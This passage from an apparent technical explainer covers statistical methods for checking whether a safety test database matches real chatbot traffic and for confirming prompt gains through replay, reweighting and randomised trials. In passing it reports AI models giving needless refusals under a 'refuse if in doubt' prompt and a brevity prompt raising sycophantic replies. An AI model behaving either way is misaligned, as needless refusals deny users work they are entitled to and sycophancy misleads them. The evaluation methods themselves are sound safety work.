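4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this with the accuracy that guessing would produce.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ held-out messages. For 1,000 messages, that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance.

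High accuracy shows that the sets differ, and the classifier can also help show how. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at which features it relies on and which messages it classifies with most confidence. The strongest clue may be trivial, such as a full stop at the end of every database case. The developer can remove that clue from both sets and retrain the classifier to see what else differs.

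All the messages from one user should go in the same part. Otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise individual users by their style, and its accuracy will be high even if the database covers the same kinds of request as real traffic. As a baseline, the developer can run the same procedure on two random groups of real users. The accuracy should then be close to 50%.

An accuracy near 50% means that this classifier found no difference with this amount of data. Suppose 1% of real messages contain coded hints about self-harm, the database has none, and the two sets are otherwise identical. Even the best possible classifier would be only 50.5% accurate. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a developer would need about 62,000 held-out messages to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If a prompt failed on half of the coded messages, those failures would add half a percentage point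 to its overall failure rate, which is a lot when that rate is about 1%. Reading the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as real is therefore worthwhile, whatever its accuracy.

In an equivalence test, the developer instead assumes that the two sets differ by at least a chosen margin, and concludes that they are similar only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) covers such tests based on measures such as maximum mean discrepancy. The developer still has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

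### Maximum mean discrepancy

Holding out part of the data is a problem for small databases, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses every message and needs no training once each message has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

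$$\text{MMD}^2(D,T) = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random database cases, $y$ and $y'$ are random real messages, and $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. MMD squared is the average similarity between two database cases, plus the average similarity between two real messages, minus twice the average similarity between a database case and a real message. If the averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.4. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The average similarity between two real messages is the baseline missing from Kaur's comparison of red-team prompts with real queries.

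A common choice for $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2b^2)$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the median distance between all pairs of messages as a standard choice for the scale $b$. To see whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the developer can mix the two sets, divide them at random many times and recalculate the MMD for each split.

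MMD also helps to locate the difference. For any message $t$, Gretton and colleagues' "witness function" is proportional to

$$E[k(x,t)] - E[k(y,t)],$$

the average similarity of $t$ to the database minus its average similarity to real traffic. Messages with the lowest values are typical of traffic and unlike the test cases, so they are good candidates to add.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two methods on text, using machine-learning papers from different fields. Their classifier distinguished the fields in every trial, and MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair of fields. The number of comparisons in MMD grows with the square of the number of messages, so Gretton and colleagues also offer a faster version, but it succeeded in only 24% to 97% of the same trials. MMD can detect only differences that the embeddings represent. If an embedding captures the subject of a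 message but not its tone, MMD will not distinguish a calm question from a desperate one on the same subject.

### Which real messages have no close neighbour?

MMD gives an average over everything, so a small group of missing messages may barely change it. A coverage check looks for such messages directly. For each real message, the developer finds the most similar case in the database. The output is the share of real messages whose best match falls below a chosen similarity $\tau$:

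$$U = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_i s(y_j, x_i) < \tau\Bigr],$$

where $m$ is the number of real messages and $s(y_j,x_i)$ is the similarity between real message $j$ and database case $i$.

The result depends heavily on $\tau$. The developer can choose it by showing people pairs of messages at different levels of similarity and asking whether a failure on one would make them worry about the other. The developer also needs a baseline, because no small set can cover everything users write. Suppose a database of 500 cases leaves 62% of real messages uncovered, and a random sample of 500 other real messages leaves 35% uncovered. The database then misses 27 percentage points more than a random sample of the same size, and much of the 62% is due to its size alone.

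The uncovered messages are more useful than the percentage because the developer can group them by subject to see where new cases are needed. The developer can then start with the groups where a bad reply would do the most harm.

Two messages can have similar embeddings but need different replies. For example, "How much paracetamol is safe for a child?" and "How much paracetamol would kill a child?" share most of their words and their subject. One case can also cover thousands of real messages, so good coverage doesn't mean that the database has the same mix of messages as real traffic.

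Running the check in the other direction gives the share of database cases that resemble no real message. A high share may be fine for a stress test, which should include rare attacks, but it is a warning sign if the developer believes the cases are typical. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) applies similar two-way measures, first developed for generated images, to simulated users. It groups behaviours, which would suit long conversations better than comparing wording.

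### Repeating the checks on later traffic

A database that matched traffic in March may not match it in September. To look for drift, the developer repeats the checks on a new sample with the same labeller, embeddings and similarity threshold. If any of these changes, the results may change even though the traffic hasn't. Comparing the new sample with both the old sample and the database shows whether the traffic changed or the database was a poor match from the start.

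Some change between samples is normal, and the developer can measure it by comparing several past weeks with one another. Even with no drift, a weekly test at the usual 5% significance level would raise two or three false alarms a year.

The new prompt can itself cause drift. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, where the set of prompts is fixed, with deployment, where the model and its users generate it together. Traffic after launch may therefore differ from the logs the developer used to check the database, so the developer should check the database again soon after each launch.

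All these checks rely on logs that may be incomplete. Williams and colleagues, for example, had to leave out temporary chats and business accounts. A database can match the available logs perfectly and still misrepresent the users missing from them.

### Does the difference change which prompt wins?

With enough data, a good classifier will nearly always find some difference between a database and real traffic. The difference matters for choosing a prompt only if it affects how the prompts compare.

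Let $d(x)$ be the failure score of the starting prompt on message $x$ minus that of the optimised prompt, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The safety gain on any set of messages is the average of $d$ over that set, so the effect of distribution shift is

$$G_D - G_T = E_D[d] - E_T[d].$$

Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference between two sets' averages for any function in a certain class. With the usual kernels, these are smooth functions with a "norm" of at most 1, where the norm grows with the size and roughness of the function. If $d$ is smooth enough to have a norm $\lVert d\rVert$, it follows that

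$$\lvert G_D - G_T\rvert \le \lVert d\rVert \cdot \text{MMD}(D,T).$$

A small MMD is therefore reassuring if the prompts' effects vary smoothly between similar messages. But nobody knows $\lVert d\rVert$ for a real prompt, and it would be large if a single word could make the model refuse. A large MMD can be harmless, because the difference may come from something that affects all the prompts equally, such as spelling mistakes.

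The direct check is to score several prompts on both sources with the same grader and compare the rankings. The database cases should be ones that the optimiser has not used, or selection noise will look like a mismatch. Suppose a developer tries five prompts on 500 database cases and on 4,000 real messages, replaying the messages under each prompt:

| Prompt | Database failures | Database rank | Real failures | Real rank |
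|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if in doubt | 5% | 1 | 2.4% | 5 |
| Ask if in doubt | 9% | 2 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Detailed rules | 11% | 3 | 1.1% | 2 |
| Short rules | 14% | 4 | 1.3% | 3 |
| Original | 18% | 5 | 1.6% | 4 |

A developer who chose by database score would ship the "refuse if in doubt" prompt and report a gain of 13 points. Failures on real messages would be 0.8 points higher than with the original prompt and 1.5 points higher than with the best of the five prompts.

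Without that prompt, the two rankings are identical. The database would still be a good guide to choosing among the other four prompts, even though its failure rates are about ten times the real ones and a classifier could probably tell the two sets apart easily.

Five prompts make ten pairs, and the database and real traffic rank six of them in the same order. That count makes the database look more accurate than it is, because some of the differences on real traffic are tiny. "Ask if in doubt" failed on 36 real messages and "detailed rules" on 44, a difference of 8 with a standard error of up to 9. The standard error is largest if no two prompts fail on the same message, and on that assumption only five pairs differ by more than two standard errors. Four of these compare "refuse if in doubt" with another prompt, and the database ranks all four in the wrong order. The fifth compares "ask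 if in doubt" with the original prompt, and the database ranks it correctly.

The prompts used in the check should vary as much as the prompts the optimiser might write. If the developer had tested only the other four, they would have seen perfect agreement and had no warning about a prompt that refuses more.

The real ranking is also a poor guide to rare harms, because 4,000 messages would include only about 40 harmful requests if these make up 1% of traffic. The developer would have to search the logs for more harmful requests and rank the prompts on those separately.

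### What can outsiders do without logs?

An outside evaluator can start with published usage figures, but these vary widely between products. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development was the largest category on Claude.ai, with over 10% of conversations, while writing, research and education each had 6% to 10%. On T-Tech's corporate platform in 2026, classifying text and extracting information from it made up about 63% of traffic, and about 12% of requests came with tools. Neither set of figures gives the share of harmful or sensitive requests.

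Public conversation datasets are skewed too. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in Claude.ai, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. But WildChat has many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has more users testing what a model can and will do. Kaur used LMSYS-Chat-1M to represent real users, so the gap between red-team prompts and everyday traffic may be larger than Kaur measured. WildChat is still useful, since replaying it gave forecasts that were less accurate than those from recent logs but better than chance.

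Exact shares may not be necessary. In the earlier two-prompt example, if all failures count equally, the measured prompt beat the strict one whenever harmful requests made up less than about 73% of messages. An outsider could be confident that an ordinary product's share is below that level without seeing its logs.

An outsider could also ask the developer to run the checks and release only the totals. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares benchmarks with about 2.2 million production requests without seeing their content, using only the number of requests in each of 20 length bands. No single benchmark matched the traffic. The aim was to test server performance, and lengths don't show what users want, but a developer could release subject shares, MMD or prompt rankings in the same way. The outsider would have to trust the developer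 to choose the sample fairly.

### What should evaluators report?

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose much of the background a reader needs. They should state which users and settings the results apply to, what the test cases contain, which languages they use, when they were created and whether they are public. If publishing the cases would help attackers, evaluators should describe them in general terms and explain how they made and checked them. ISED also recommends disclosing any ties to the developer and keeping a large part of a test set private so that developers don't train on it.

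OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls for enough detail about the tasks or their distribution for readers to understand what is being tested. It also calls for a description of how closely the test reflects the evaluator's broader claim. Neither guide specifies how to measure this, so an evaluator could comply by writing that the cases are "realistic".

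ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model scores 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. This interval only accounts for the uncertainty from sampling questions of the same kind. If users ask different kinds of questions, a safety score could change by much more.

A more useful report would give the results of the comparison with traffic alongside the score. For the invented database in this section, these could include the share of real messages with no close match among the 500 cases, which was 62%, compared with 35% for a random sample of the same size. The report would also give the date of the logs, any users they exclude, and the rankings of all five prompts on both sources. These rankings would show that the prompt that scored best on the database did worst on real messages.

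## How can the gain on real traffic be estimated and confirmed?

The easiest way to estimate the gain on real traffic is to reuse the scores from the evaluation database and change only their weights. A better estimate requires a sample of real conversations, and confirming the gain requires giving some users replies generated with the new prompt.

### What reweighting costs

Let $W_j$ be the share of real traffic in stratum $j$, and $\hat g_j$ the fall in the failure rate measured on that stratum's test cases. The reweighted gain is

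$$\hat G_T = \sum_j W_j\,\hat g_j.$$

Each case in stratum $j$ then has a weight of $W_j/w_j$, where $w_j$ is the stratum's share of the database. The estimate is right on average only if, within each stratum, prompts fail as often on test cases as on real messages.

Reweighting also wastes most of the data. In the earlier two-prompt example, harmful, sensitive and ordinary requests made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the database but 1%, 4% and 95% of traffic. With 1,000 cases, each harmful request has a weight of 0.0125, each sensitive one 0.27 and each ordinary one 19, so 50 ordinary requests carry 95% of the total weight. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts the case weights $a_i$ into an effective sample size:

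$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{18{,}061} \approx 55.$$

The 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 55 random conversations according to Kish's formula, a rule of thumb that assumes results vary equally in every stratum. The figure is about 75 if we instead use the example's failure rates and assume the two prompts fail independently. The measured prompt's true failure rate on traffic is 1.9 percentage points lower than the strict prompt's, but the reweighted estimate of that difference has a standard error of 2.1 points.

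A single failure can also change the estimate a lot. The measured prompt fails on 0.8% of traffic. In about 78% of databases like this one, it would pass all 50 ordinary requests, and the estimate would be near 0.3%. If it failed one of the 50, the estimate would rise to about 2.2%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in a related method, which has high variance when a few failures carry most of the weight.

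Reweighting also increases selection noise if the developer uses the reweighted score to pick the prompt. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the best of 20 equally good prompts appears to gain about 1.8 points on 1,000 equally weighted cases, but 7.6 points with an effective sample of 55. It may be better to choose among a few prompts that do well in every stratum and use reweighting only to describe the chosen prompt.

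Capping the largest weights is a common remedy, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that it generally introduces bias. In the example, capping the weights of ordinary requests at 5 raises the effective sample size only from 55 to 71, but it also raises the expected difference between the two prompts from 1.9 points to 3.0, because sensitive questions now count for too much. Collecting another 500 ordinary requests would help far more.

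Weighting cannot correct for a stratum that has no cases in the database. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the formal condition that a weighted estimate is unbiased only if the sampling can reach every kind of case that might fail. If 3% of a product's traffic is in Spanish and the database is entirely in English, the developer can still state a range, since the Spanish messages could move the overall gain by up to 3 points in either direction. For most products, that range would be wider than the gain itself.

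### Oversampling risky conversations from the logs

A developer with logs can avoid the assumption about behaviour within strata by sampling real messages. A simple random sample contains few failures, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. The correction is reliable because the developer set the sampling rates and knows them exactly.

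In an invented example, a million logged conversations include 1,000 failures. A classifier that uses little compute flags 20,000 conversations, including 800 of the failures. The developer can grade only 10,000 conversations.

| Sample | Expected failures in sample | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 10 | 32% |
| 5,000 flagged, 5,000 unflagged | 201 | 21% |
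| 2,200 flagged, 7,800 unflagged | 90 | 18% |

The split in the last row is close to the best possible and is as precise as a random sample of about 31,000 conversations. Most of the graded conversations are still ones that look harmless. The 200 failures that the classifier missed cause most of the uncertainty, because they are hard to find and each one found represents about 126 conversations. A developer who graded only flagged conversations would not find any of these failures.

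*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends combining two sampling methods. Stratified sampling holds up better when the classifier's scores are poor, while sampling in proportion to estimated risk is more efficient when failures are rare and the scores are reliable.

The logs only record how the old prompt failed, so the developer has to replay the sampled conversations under both prompts to estimate a gain. That estimate is subject to the limits of replay. Oversampling also requires permission to use private conversations, and it can't show how the prompt would do with future users.

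### Choosing by the worst stratum

A developer who doesn't know the traffic shares can choose the prompt with the lowest failure rate in its worst stratum:

$$p^\star = \arg\min_p\, \max_j\, r_j(p).$$

In the two-prompt example, the strict prompt's worst rate is 20%, on sensitive questions, and the measured prompt's is 6%, so choosing by worst rate favours the measured prompt whatever the mix of questions. This method protects small groups of users whose results an average would hide, but it gives up some average performance. It also treats a 6% rate of harmful help as no worse than a 6% rate of needless refusals, unless the developer first multiplies each rate by its severity. A stratum in which every prompt does badly can determine which prompt is chosen.

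Noise is also a problem, because the highest of many uncertain rates is often high by chance. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, tested the rule on the quality of medical and financial answers, not on safety. They scored 55 system prompts on 20 questions rephrased for 24 groups, for instance to suggest low financial literacy. With three quality measures for each group, each prompt had 72 scores. They then tested the chosen prompts on 40 new questions with five models in both subjects.

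In those ten settings, we can compare the prompt with the best worst score during selection to the prompt with the best average. On new questions, the first had a better worst score in only three settings, tied in three and lost in four. A weighted mixture of prompts, with a limit on how much average quality could fall, beat the average-based choice in eight. But if the product applies the mixture by picking a prompt at random for each conversation, someone with a harmful request can keep opening new conversations until they get the most permissive prompt.

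A less extreme rule considers only plausible mixes. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) optimises prompts against the worst distribution within a set distance of a reference distribution. Similarly, a developer who believes that between 0.5% and 2% of messages are harmful could judge each prompt by its worst average score within that range.

Another approach sets a hard limit on errors in one stratum and minimises them elsewhere. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied it to prompts for guardrails, models that read a message or reply and block it or let it through. They accepted a prompt only if an upper confidence bound on the share of attacks it misses was below a chosen limit, then kept the accepted prompt that let through the most harmless cases. All 24 accepted prompts, under limits of 10%, 20% or 30%, stayed within their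 limits on test data.

A stricter limit on missed attacks can block many more harmless cases. With GPT-4o-mini on one set of attacks hidden in documents, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% cut the share of harmless cases let through from 86% to 58% for one of the two methods. In four of 12 settings, the other method found no prompt it could accept. The confidence bound also requires many attack cases. With 20 candidate prompts and an overall error probability of 10%, a prompt that misses nothing needs 51 attack cases to meet a 10% limit and 528 to meet a 1% limit.

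Jawad and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if the attacks, the users or the judging model change. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), an earlier method of this kind, has an extension for cases where deployment differs from the test cases. The usual bounds can't be relied on when there is such a difference. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) compares several such methods outside prompt selection, and finds that even very cautious bounds don't guarantee safety when the data come from the wrong distribution.

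### When the grader's false alarms outnumber the failures

Harmful failures are so rare in ordinary traffic that the grader can be the main obstacle to seeing a gain. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and a new prompt halves the true failure rate:

| Where | True rate | Measured rate | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test database | 40% → 20% | 36.6% → 18.8% | 49% |
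| Real traffic | 0.1% → 0.05% | 1.089% → 1.045% | 4% |

An improvement that looks large on the database barely shows on real traffic. Under the old prompt, the grader flags 1,089 replies per 100,000, but only 90 of them are real failures. A trial using this grader would need about 840,000 conversations per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the change, compared with about 47,000 using a perfect grader.

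A small rise in the false-alarm rate would hide the gain. If the new prompt adds cautious wording that raises false alarms from 1% to 1.05%, the measured failure rate goes up slightly even though real failures have halved.

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model graders. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $s$ the share of failures caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is

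$$\hat R = \frac{\hat p - f}{s - f}.$$

With the exact values of $s$ and $f$, the corrected rate equals the true 0.1%. But if the developer believes $f$ is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If $f$ is really 0.8%, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates were negative on a film catalogue with only three labelled examples of one class.

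Estimating $f$ well enough takes a lot of labelling. If people check 1,000 acceptable replies, a 1% false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, three times the failure rate in question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling budget between the two kinds of example. Reusing one set of labels assumes that the grader makes the same errors everywhere, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, so the developer should label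 replies from both prompts.

People's time is often better spent reading the flagged replies. At these rates, they would read about 1,090 of every 100,000 replies and discard about 1,000 false alarms, leaving 90 confirmed failures under the old prompt and 45 under the new. The readers should not know which prompt produced which reply.

Good production graders must have a false-alarm rate far below 1%. Williams and colleagues measured between about 4 and 110 harmful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, depending on the category. Those counts include any false alarms, so in the rarest category the grader can't have flagged more than about 0.004% of acceptable replies.

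A low flagged rate doesn't show that the grader catches most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a grader used on live transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns people found, and argues that a near-zero rate from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested ten grading prompts on 100 conversations, about half of which had a safety problem. In 75% of cases, the best prompt agreed with the paper's labels on whether there was a problem, and an independent human annotator agreed in 71%. The 75% is the best of ten results, so chance probably raised it somewhat.

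### From shadow runs to random assignment

A live trial can begin without showing users anything new. In a shadow run, the product answers each message under the old prompt and also generates a second reply under the new prompt. Only the graders see the second reply. This resembles replay, but it uses today's messages and the product's current software. It roughly doubles the cost of generating replies, and the developer has to stop the hidden reply from sending emails or changing files. A shadow run can't show how users would respond to the new replies.

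To confirm the gain on real traffic, the developer gives the new prompt to a random group of users and keeps the rest on the old one. Assignment should be by user, because someone who meets a strict prompt in one conversation and a lenient one in the next will carry what they learned from one to the other. It should be random because users and usage change over time. For example, the 2026 audit *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* covers two studies of a career-reflection agent that lacked random assignment. The prompt and the participants changed together, so differences in the agent's behaviour could come from either.

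*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a trial that followed this order, though it tested a redesigned assistant instead of a safety prompt. Replay had predicted fewer replies that offered or arranged a transfer to a human agent. The developers then gave the new version to 1,346 users and the old one to 1,328. Replies that transferred users at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and replies that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the share of actual handoffs hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. A safety trial could similarly find that replies get better grades without any benefit to users.

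The closest published trial of optimised system prompts comes from Slingshot AI, the maker of the mental-health chatbot Ash. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimised Ash's system prompt over eight rounds. In each round, a team of AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote new prompts, which clinicians reviewed. One to three of these then went to randomly chosen users for about 48 hours, alongside the current prompt. The target was next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day. Safety was only a constraint, in that a prompt could not win if it made safety violations or sycophancy worse.

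The winning prompts' measured gains multiply to a 29.4% improvement in retention. Zhu and colleagues recognised that this includes selection noise, so they pulled each measured gain $y$ towards the average effect $\mu$ of all 19 prompts tested:

$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_y^2}\,(y - \mu),$$

where $\tau$ is the estimated spread of true effects and $s_y$ is the standard error of $y$. The noisier the measurement, the closer the result is to the average. In the last round a measured gain of 6.5% became 2.5%. The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. So live trials need the same protection against luck as offline tests, either a correction like this one or a fresh trial of the winner.

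The safety gate did catch one bad prompt. In the fourth round, a version that asked for brevity raised sycophantic replies from 2.7% to 13.8%, so the gate barred it from winning. About 90 replies per prompt would be enough to detect a difference that large. Safety violations were much rarer, at 0.018% of replies under the current prompt and 0.010% to 0.025% under the three new ones. Detecting even a doubling from 0.018% would take about 130,000 replies per prompt, but Zhu and colleagues describe each round as producing thousands of conversations. The gate was therefore a reasonable guard against a large deterioration, but a poor way to identify the safest prompt.

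Retention could conflict with safety if some users return because they have become dependent on the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues defend using retention with evidence that users who engage more with Ash improve more on a depression questionnaire, but this evidence is correlational. A trial with harmful replies and over-refusal as its main outcomes would answer the question more directly, but it would need to be far larger.

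### How many conversations does a trial need?

To tell a failure rate $p_0$ from a lower rate $p_1$ with 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

conversations. If the old prompt fails 10 times in 100,000 and the new one 5 times, $n$ is about 470,000. The whole trial then depends on roughly 47 failures in one group and 24 in the other.

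Conversations from the same user tend to have similar results, which further raises the number of conversations needed. If each user has ten conversations and their results have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 890,000 conversations. A product with 20,000 conversations a day that splits its traffic evenly would take three months to collect them. If only 5% of users got the new prompt, collecting enough conversations for that group would take nearly two and a half years. Oversampling flagged conversations would reduce the number to grade, but the trial would still need the same amount of traffic.

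Over-refusal is much easier to test because it is more common. Detecting a rise in needless refusals from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 conversations per group. A small company may therefore be able to confirm that its new prompt hasn't made the product less useful, even if it can never confirm a fall in severe harm this way.

Small trials often end with no severe failures, but the new prompt's failure rate may still be higher than the old one's. If a prompt fails at rate $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-r)^n$, which drops to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. By this "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 conversations without a failure is about 30 in 100,000, three times the old prompt's rate in the example. If the grader catches only a fifth of failures, the limit rises to about 150 in 100,000.

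Looking for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could rule out only new kinds more common than 2.9 in 100,000. This limit is about $20/n$ instead of $3/n$.

The developer should fix the length of the trial and the stopping rules before it starts. Checking for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stopping as soon as one appears, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The developer should require less evidence to stop early for harm than for success, because a mistaken stop for harm loses only some time.

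Suppose the old prompt fails 10 times in 100,000 conversations, and the developer plans to stop if the new one fails six or more times in its first 20,000, where two failures would be expected at the old rate. An equally safe prompt would trigger this rule less than 2% of the time, and one that fails four times as often would trigger it about 81% of the time. But a prompt that doubles the failure rate would go undetected almost 80% of the time. Ash's trials also used real-time monitoring, which automatically restored the old prompt if the chatbot followed its crisis procedures less well.

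### Is it fair to test prompts on users?

Some users in a trial will get the worse prompt, and few of them will know they are in a trial. This may matter little for a shopping assistant, but a bad reply from a mental-health chatbot to someone in crisis could contribute to a death. Neither a terms-of-service clause nor a large sample makes that acceptable.

However, a developer who gives the new prompt to everyone at once also experiments on users, with no comparison group and no limit on how many it affects. If a prompt that looked safer offline raises the failure rate from 10 to 20 in 100,000, the number of extra failures in a million conversations will be about 100. A first stage limited to 5% of those conversations would contain about five extra failures. The case for a trial is strongest when the offline evidence is good enough to justify trying the new prompt but leaves real doubt about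 whether it is safer than the old one.

When the evidence already favours a new prompt, keeping users on the old one puts them at risk. Slingshot AI's policy forbids keeping people on a prompt that the company strongly believes is worse, so no group stayed on Ash's original prompt for all eight rounds. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to estimate the total gain by multiplying the gains from separate rounds. An independent ethics board reviewed the study and classed it as exempt from full oversight.

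Excluding people who seem to be in crisis would protect them during the trial, but the developer would then release a prompt untested on the users with most to lose. Instead, clinicians could first review the new prompt's shadow replies to these users, then watch their conversations closely once the live trial begins. For the rarest and most severe harms, the developer shouldn't wait for enough failures to reach statistical significance. It has to use stress tests to decide whether the prompt is acceptable before any user sees it, and can then use the trial to measure more common failures.
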